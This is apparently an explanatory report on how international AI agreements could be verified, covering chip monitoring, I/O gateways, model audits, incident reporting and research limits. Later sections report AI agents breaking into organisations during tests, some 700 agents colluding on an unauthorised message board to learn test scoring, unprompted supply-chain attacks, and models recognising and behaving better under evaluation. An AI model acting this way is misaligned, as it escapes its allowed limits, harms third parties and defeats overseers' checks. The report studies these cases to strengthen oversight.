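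Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors need not accept any mismatch in results. In tests with standard software on Nvidia chips, results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, model, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests were the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of the conditions that must match, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the host can log it as one extra number per step.

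Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so inspectors would not have to trust any AI chip. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed had warned that imitating AI chips in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using them. To limit the work, Cankaya proposes checking only a small random sample of records. If a host falsified one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of exposing it, however many records there were. Cankaya estimates that these checks would need tens to hundreds of ordinary processors.

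Rounding errors can even help inspectors detect undeclared requests. If a host secretly added its own requests to the declared ones, the chip would often add numbers in a different order, which would change the last digits of the results. New software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek produces the same results regardless of the number of requests. This makes recomputation easier but removes the clue, so an agreement might have to require software that preserves it.

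Cankaya tested the program on a small model and only for inference. Exact recomputation of training is harder, because more of the software adds numbers in no fixed order. Developers can use versions with a fixed order, and Cankaya says DeepSeek already prefers them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead accepts small numerical differences. A customer recomputes selected blocks of training inside a protected area of a processor, uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records, and checks that the numbers are close enough. That may satisfy a company that doubts its cloud provider, but a rival government would also have to trust whoever made the processor.

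A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace recomputation. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. For now it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a fairly small model, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. The host commits to all the intermediate values, and the inspectors follow a random path from the output back to the input, checking each step. This gives them a chance of catching an error but doesn't prove that there is none.

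### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, one of which consists of recomputation and power sensors. In principle, each layer could check every part of an agreement by itself. The scheme is based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | What it can show | What can defeat it | What it still needs |
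|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | What code and data a chip used | Security flaws, or a back door from the designer or manufacturer | Vetted designs in leading chips, and a way to recognise disguised models and data |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Encryption without a shared key, or traffic that avoids the tap | Taps for the fastest links, and software to interpret the traffic |
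| Power and other physical sensors, with recomputation | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity | Hidden work within the margin of error, or faked records that survive recomputation | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted clusters and better tests for fakes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports | A small, loyal or frightened team | Safe contact with inspectors, and a way for staff to see what their employer declared |
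| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Well-prepared liars | Agreed questions that avoid unrelated secrets |
| National intelligence | Violations that the host would never show an inspector | Good counter-intelligence | Evidence that other governments can check |

Security features in chips offer inspectors the closest view of a data centre's work. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is an approved version. That software could keep a log that the chip signs. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

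But these features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's equivalent technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Nvidia alone should ship more than four million chips in 2026, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

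Separate devices avoid this problem because states can design them for security rather than speed and attach them to existing chips. Taps inside a cluster could in theory capture almost everything the chips exchange. But the fastest connections are often part of the chip's own package, so engineers might have to redesign those connections before attaching a tap.

Power sensors are easier to fit, and a recent experiment shows both their promise and a serious weakness. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Earlier studies had trained software to recognise forbidden work with up to 98% accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43% when an operator disguised training in a way the software hadn't seen. Kimpson's monitor learned only what permitted work looks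 like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The monitor's alarm level has to be set using a trustworthy recording of permitted work on the host's own chips. Kimpson found that if training made up about 5% of that recording, the monitor could completely miss one kind of hidden training and show no sign of failure. It would still detect ordinary training, so inspectors who tested it that way would not notice the problem. They would therefore have to supervise the recording closely.

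The experiment was also small, with one chip, a tiny model and an operator who did not adapt to the monitor. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 27,000 a day. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating anything.

The three layers that rely on people need no new hardware and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret would be hard to keep. People could also report tampering with the chips or sensors, which would strengthen the technical layers. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know about a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the AI systems doing this work to report violations too, although someone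 could remove that behaviour.

### How much do extra layers help?

If three independent layers each catch half of all violations, a violation has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of escaping all of them, so together they catch 87.5%. The state in the earlier example, which would gain 100 from cheating and lose 50 if caught, is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 67%, so the three layers together would deter it but a single layer would not.

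The benefit shrinks if the layers share a weakness. Suppose a third of all violations use a trick that defeats all three layers, such as corrupting the trusted cluster that analyses their data. If each layer still catches half of all violations, it must catch three quarters of those that don't use the trick. Together, the layers then catch about 66% of all violations, slightly too few to deter that state. The second and third layers add nothing if all three catch the same violations.

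Baker and colleagues' two technical layers outside the chip, network taps and power sensors, could fail together because both could send their data to the same trusted cluster. Whistleblowers are less likely to fail for the same reason as a sensor, so a government choosing a third layer might do better to add a whistleblower programme than another device, even if the device caught more violations by itself.

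One layer of verification can also back up another only if both check the same thing. Three reliable ways to confirm declared training runs would not reveal an undeclared run on the same chips.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Monitoring every chip would take a huge number of devices, so Naci Cankaya and four co-authors propose watching the connections between a data centre and the outside world instead. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway through which all the data has to pass. It would work like this:

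1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that the sender could use to hide a message, such as certain identification numbers. The replacements are random numbers that the two sides generate jointly. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.
2. The gateway holds packets for a moment and releases them on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send a message through their timing.
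3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
4. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The inspectors can watch the host's parts of the gateway in the same way.

The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the host has to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where the answers are recomputed. If the host can't produce the data, or the recomputed answers don't match, it hasn't explained everything that left the building.

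The splitters let each side check the other's equipment without interfering with it, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. This is a major advantage because proving that a finished chip has no back door may be impossible without destroying it. The researchers cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Hashes can still leak secrets if they cover too little text. If each hash covered a single token, an inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary, look for matches, and recover the model's answer token by token. The researchers calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

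The host would have to store the original data for as long as inspectors might ask for it. The researchers estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and more efficient storage could greatly reduce that expense. They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the staff.

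The gateway has so far been tested only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100,000 megabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built traffic filters that run at that speed, so the individual parts look feasible, but nobody has shown that the whole gateway works or let professional attackers try to defeat it.

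The largest known leak comes from the small mismatches that inspectors tolerate when they recompute a model's answers. The researchers estimate that these leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya's method of exact recomputation could prevent most of this leakage if it works for the largest models. A host could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but could leak only about one kilobit a day that way.

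The gateway also can't stop a forbidden calculation inside the building. It only makes the results hard to get out, and some useful results are very short, such as whether an experiment worked. Inspectors would still need sensors or taps inside the site, and would have to make sure that no data left by radio, through the power lines or in someone's pocket.

### Could the monitoring equipment be misused?

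A state could hide tools for spying or sabotage in a device that monitors a rival's best computers. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that both sides use and inspect. The host could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit how much data they can send. It could also keep them off the internet, so that the inspecting state couldn't switch them all off with one message. These measures work better for a simple sensor than for an advanced processor.

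Equipment that can block computation is riskier than equipment that only records it. Baker and colleagues consider chips that must regularly receive a digital licence to keep running, an idea Scher and colleagues also raised. A rival could withhold licences in an unrelated dispute, so an agreement could require several parties to approve a shutdown. It could also let the host's own chips issue the licences while inspectors watch the requests, so inspectors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one.

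Governments could also use the system against their own people. To satisfy inspectors using the gateway, a host might have to keep a year of its users' conversations with AI, which would interest police and foreign spies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and partly for this reason they would limit it to large-scale computing. Better lie detectors would make staff interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research into them because governments could abuse the technology.

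### How soon could it work?

The most hopeful assessment comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. To avoid relying on good luck, they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
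- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computing produces much more capable AI.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

They still concluded that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort, though not today. They rated a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies as only "maybe" verifiable after five years of work. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even then, because weapons move around and armies won't let rivals examine them. States could already verify some easier agreements, such as one to pool computing resources for a shared project.

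The plan depends on a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. The host's machines would produce cryptographic commitments to all their work, so that any later change to the data could be detected. The neutral centre would then check the underlying data against the rules without showing it to either side. The commitments could come from confidential computing in existing chips or from new network equipment, and using both would give inspectors two sources of evidence that rely on different hardware.

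Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. That timeline for separate devices seems more plausible for a first version than for equipping the whole industry. Baker and colleagues say precise measurements may require one device per chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using network equipment on a large scale remain unclear.

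The two reports broadly agree that verification is achievable, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage is an author of both, and Aaron Scher, whose proposals appeared earlier, is among the Oxford authors. Both also rely mainly on analysis of possible designs rather than tests of complete systems.

| Component | How far it had got by late 2026 | What researchers expect it to take |
|---|---|---|
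| Confidential computing | On sale in some leading AI chips, but probably not secure enough against a hostile state | Several years for new security features to spread, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Statistical checks of inference | Working software that anyone can download | No added cost for the host in the basic version, according to Karvonen and colleagues |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Working software, tested on a small model | Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, according to Cankaya |
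| Power monitoring | Laboratory tests, including Kimpson's on a single chip | Perhaps one sensor per chip, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Gateway for all traffic | A design and a slow simulation | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
| Neutral data centre | A design | Part of a system that could work within a few years, according to Harack and colleagues |

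Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method to check the work of one rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Moving from one rack to 100,000 chips would mostly mean adding equipment, if Cankaya and colleagues are right, but security would become much harder to maintain.

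Amodo builds this technology and so has an interest in promoting it, which means attempts to break such systems will be better evidence than its own account. The startup Lucid Computing, which contributed to the same article, has set up racks of H100 servers for these attempts. A government-funded team of attackers decides what to test there and publishes both failures and successes.

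## How could safety tests, incident reports and research limits be checked?

Sensors and hashes can show how a data centre used its chips, but most of Burnham's proposals concern how developers behave. An outsider can check a promise about behaviour only if it specifies an action, who must take it and a deadline. The table rewrites 10 Downing Street's four published guardrails to include these details, using invented numbers.

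| Guardrail | A version an outsider could test | What that version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The developer can stop every running copy of a named model within 15 minutes, and proves it in an unannounced drill | Whether the AI "does what we want", and copies the developer doesn't know about |
| Openness about risks | The developer reports every event that meets an agreed definition within 72 hours of learning of it | Risks the developer has not noticed or has avoided looking for |
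| Independent checks | A named institute gets a specified kind of access to each new model 30 days before the developer releases it or uses it in its own research | Whether the institute's tests are any good |
| AI as a force for good, kept from bad actors | An outside team tries to steal the model's weights every year and publishes how far it got | Whether AI does more good than harm |

Rewording could not make the whole fourth guardrail testable, because people who agreed on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether it was a force for good. Human control is partly testable, since a drill can show that a developer is able to stop its systems. But Burnham wants control "at every level" of AI development, according to WSOC-TV, and there is no obvious test for that.

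The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports a similar division. It lists things that outsiders could check now or soon, including how much computing a developer uses, where its training data came from and whether it followed its declared testing procedures. The methods it describes are human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that produces verifiable records of what it ran, and protection for whistleblowers. But according to the paper, current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too unreliable to prove anything to another party. An inspector can therefore more easily confirm that a developer ran the promised tests than that the model is safe.

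Some developers have already written the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and an auditor could check whether they follow the procedures in them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, although China's Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments.

### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user. What they can find depends heavily on their access to the model, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed treaties (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). With black-box access, evaluators can only send questions and read the answers, as a customer would. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further.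 Further training matters because a model that refuses a task, or pretends to be incapable of it, may do it after a little retraining.

Evaluators also need to test the model without its safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with the company's filters against cyberattack requests switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install, in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A test with the filters on would also have been useful, because it would have measured the product that customers get, but it might have hidden what the model would do if someone stole it or got round the filters.

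Evaluators need time to try many versions of each question, because a small change in wording can change the result. They also need to know about the model's training, since a model that has already seen the test questions may only be repeating memorized answers. Private evaluators usually lack national security expertise. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use theirs to judge which abilities would be dangerous in practice.

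A developer could pass a test with one model and release another. To prevent this, the evaluator could hash the tested model's weights and the developer could promise to run only those weights. But companies update their models often, and even a tiny update changes the hash, so an agreement would have to say which changes require a new test. An institute that kept a copy of the tested model could also apply Karvonen and colleagues' statistical check to the public version's answers, if the developer disclosed the random numbers it used to generate them. Neither method covers a model that the developer keeps in-house and doesn't declare.

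Many developers would hesitate to give a foreign institute their weights. The UN board suggests using confidential computing to run the evaluator's secret questions on the developer's secret model and reveal only the final result. This works for a fixed list of questions but is less suitable for red-teaming, in which an expert attacks the model and has to see each answer to decide what to try next. The board also doubts that the method is secure against every government.

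### When the model knows it is a test

AISI has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. This is partly because nobody can think of every way a model might cause harm. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a lot since then. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that the field still lacks tests that stay reliable as models increasingly notice them. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an AI system had identified the institute by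 name, despite measures meant to prevent this, and had also identified one of its human operators.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Evaluators who ran 500 tests would have a 39% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. If the model could not recognise tests, the chance would be over 99%. Running more tests helps only if some of them are realistic enough that the model does not recognise them.

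A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and evaluators can partly check for this if they have white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognize tests, and the model then behaved worse in some tests. An outside evaluator would need white-box access to repeat that experiment. Evaluators can also replay real customer requests so that the test looks like ordinary use, but this raises privacy problems.

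A failed safety test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that attacks a simulated company has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the company was fake. It might be more restrained with a real target, but AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026.

### Who gets to test

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it gave similar American organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. The company said only a set of American organisations could use the model.

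Politico later reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Press accounts differ on how far the companies complied. Mint mentions only Mythos 5.1, while Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic refused a second time within a month.

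AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. If the American policy was as firm as the official claimed, Astra suggests that it can delay AISI's access without ending it. But Reuters, in The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, pointed out that the refusal had raised doubts about Britain's reliance on cooperation. A government can also cut off foreign evaluators without meaning to. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

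Governments could accept each other's test results. Scholefield and colleagues expect that national institutes may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so other governments would have to trust the results. That would leave most of the work on American models to the American institute, which has about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK institute shares open-source code and guidance that other countries can use to build their own testing platforms. If two institutes used the same tools on a model that both could access, each could check whether the other reported its results honestly.

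Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator for American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI) reports that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see far more than someone who tests a finished model for a few weeks. Other governments would want to know who picks the evaluators and whether they can publish what they find.

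### A treaty built on audits

Scholefield and colleagues would make audits compulsory. Their proposed treaty would apply to civilian and military models above a compute threshold, and would need both the United States and China to join. It has five main parts:

- National AI safety institutes set the threshold and revise it as technology changes.
- Institutes or other public bodies test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to at least some of its internals.
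- Accredited private firms audit each developer's security and risk management. They also judge its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry for how seriously an organisation takes safety.
- Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing they use.
- Governments verify compliance by tracking AI hardware through sales reports, customs data and financial records, looking for data centres from a distance, and allowing routine or challenge inspections, perhaps by an international body.

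If an institute decides that a model poses an unacceptable risk, its government must make sure that development pauses.

The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks now arise earlier, while developers are still building a model, so it makes sense to test during development. Under the treaty, institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, and a pause follows if they determine that it isn't. But with current tests, an honest institute would often be unable to reach either conclusion, and the treaty doesn't say what happens then.

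The treaty's effect therefore depends on whether the developer must prove that its model is safe or the institute must prove that it is dangerous. The campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove safety. Few frontier models could pass that test, so the treaty would come close to a ban. Almost every model could go ahead if the institute had to prove danger. The researcher Luca Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a trial of whether a model helps non-experts with the steps of making a biological weapon. A test of hard biology questions would not be enough, since a model can answer them and still be little help to a novice.

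The nuclear industry can set a more precise standard. American regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 a year that a reactor's core is damaged. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on AI models. Developers can instead submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. A safety case doesn't make up for the missing data, but it lets an auditor see which assumptions to challenge.

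Security and governance audits are closer to ready because other dangerous industries already use them. An auditor can check whether staff can copy a model's weights onto a personal laptop, or whether anyone has rehearsed the emergency plan. These audits would suit a first G20 agreement better than a certificate of safety. They are also less likely than model tests to require access to sensitive information, so private firms could do more of the auditing.

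The UN board describes a lighter system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check that the developer had done so. This check works when developers rent their computers, but Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. The board acknowledges that developers could avoid the check by renting computers in a country outside the agreement.

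### What the break-ins of 2026 revealed

The break-ins by AI agents happened during testing, before the models reached customers. An agreement that covered only released products would not have applied to any of them. The table shows how long it took for the public to learn about three cases.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 5 days |
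| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July, from Anthropic | About 4 months |
| An Anthropic model files false visa applications | May and August | October, from Anthropic | About 5 months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim raised the alarm. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know it had anything to report, so a strict reporting duty would not have made it report the attack during that week. This gap also means that OpenAI failed the part of Burnham's first guardrail about being able to tell when AI is going wrong.

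The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened because misconfigured tests gave the models internet access. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government website for Medicare statistics. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

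Independent investigators learned much more about the Hugging Face attack once they could study the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The evidence for the count is stronger than the evidence for the motive, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

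Government testing can cause incidents too. In October, the AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during the institute's testing. A reporting duty that applied only to companies would not cover such incidents.

### What a reporting duty must say

More than 20 national leaders called in September 2026 for mandatory safety tests and shared incident reporting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The British government was asked in a letter published by UK Parliament what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate.

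The definition of an incident has to cover near misses as well as harm. The OECD's public monitor separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its software had to classify a warning about self-improving AI (OECD, *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution*, 2026). A definition based on events would be easier to apply to reporting by developers. "Unauthorised access to a computer" would cover the Hugging Face attack but arguably not the visa applications, since anyone may fill in a public form. "Any action outside the environment to which the developer meant to confine the system" would cover both.

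A reporting deadline needs a defined starting point. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Counting from discovery is fair to a developer that didn't know about an incident, but it also benefits one that doesn't look for incidents. Counting from the incident itself would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack before it knew its agents were involved. It would be better to count from discovery and separately require developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs.

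Those logs would also let auditors estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a developer's agents had a million sessions in a year and escaped in 100 of them. An auditor who read 10,000 sessions at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one escape. Software could read many more, and the auditor could start with sessions that contacted an outside address. This would help only if the logs were complete, so auditors would also need to compare them with reports from victims, internet companies and government cyber agencies.

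Even a prompt incident report comes after the incident. Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia, argued in November 2026 that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to others before anyone misuses it. Under his proposal, as described by Biometric Update, developers would confidentially notify a regulator in advance and limit who can use the model's most dangerous abilities.

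### Could inspectors verify a limit on research?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. If so, the stage should not begin before about 11 January 2027. Outsiders have no good way to confirm the delay. Inspectors at a data centre could look for a large training run, but a developer can also make progress through small experiments and better algorithms.

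Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could verify a much stronger limit, a ban on research that advances frontier AI. Burnham has not proposed such a ban. It would accompany the compute caps in Scher and his colleagues' draft treaty, since better algorithms would otherwise weaken those caps. The ban might also cover designing better AI chips and ways of training models across scattered sites, which would make cheating easier. Scher doesn't say exactly which research the ban should cover, a serious gap because inspectors can't enforce a rule without knowing what it forbids.

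Research limits would be hardest to check for small experiments. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s draw about 11 kW, roughly a thousandth of the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite evidence became reliable. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

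Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which helps inspectors. It also helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the estimate speculative. If 30,000 people do such work today, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000.

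Scher lists 28 methods, some of which prevent violations rather than detect them. The list includes the whistleblower schemes and staff interviews that Baker and colleagues also describe. The table shows five other methods and their main weaknesses.

| Method | What it could reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | What a declared developer does from day to day | Work done somewhere else |
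| Compulsory records | Mismatches between notes, code and computing logs | Missing or invented records |
| AI review of all code | Forbidden methods in a declared developer's code | Code kept off the system, or a reviewer that someone has tricked |
| Tests for unexplained gains | Progress that permitted work can't account for | Secret models, and models that hide their abilities |
| Review of training on monitored chips | Secret research that someone is now using at scale | Training on unmonitored chips |

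The last method would not require inspectors to find the secret laboratory. A violator could develop a new algorithm on a few hidden chips, but would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitored all the large clusters, they could check the code used there for undeclared methods. This depends on finding any hidden data centres, which Scher considers the hardest part of the problem. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator would need only the chips and a capable model.

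AI reviewers could read far more code than people can, and keep most of it confidential by showing inspectors only what they flag. But if 10 out of 100,000 changes to a developer's code were forbidden, a reviewer that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Inspectors would have to read a lot of permitted code, including some that the developer wanted to keep secret.

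Records and interviews work best together. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a hidden project tends to leave traces. Inspectors can also question several people separately about the same experiment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government could watch the interview to prevent abuse, but a researcher is unlikely to expose a government project with an official in the room. Lie detectors would add little because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

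Developers could also have five or more employees from different departments regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is taking place. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. An employee who must sign has to ask questions first, and then has a personal reason to report the truth. But the signatures would prove little by themselves, and a determined government could find five people to lie.

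Scher models whistleblower rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The same percentages would produce very different rewards under existing AI laws. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career in AI. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would produce a reward of €60 million to €180 million. Neither law would help an employee of a secret state project, because the government would not fine itself. For these employees, Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and asylum for the whole family.

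Such schemes also need changes in national law. An employee who describes a training run to a foreign inspector may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, or committing espionage if the work is classified. A G20 declaration cannot remove that risk, so each member would have to make it legal for its citizens to talk to inspectors.

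## Would the United States, China and other governments accept inspection?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to let the other's inspectors into its AI data centres. Both said in autumn 2026 that they wanted some kind of safety arrangement, and a larger group of governments called for an international body to verify compliance. Each government's statements about rules, secrets and chips, and the inspection it has accepted for other technologies, suggest how much it would accept for AI.

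### Washington

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The same day he said that he and Xi thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When reporters asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports. He then told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times.

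These statements are compatible if Trump mainly objects to other people making the rules. He rejects rules that a world body could apply to American companies, but may consider rules he negotiates himself with China, the one rival he takes seriously. The American vote against the UN panel's members and American pressure on the G20 not to create new oversight bodies both fit this reading. A less generous explanation is that he tells each audience what it wants to hear. Before Xi's visit in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Either way, his promise of moderate regulation commits him to very little because it comes without definitions.

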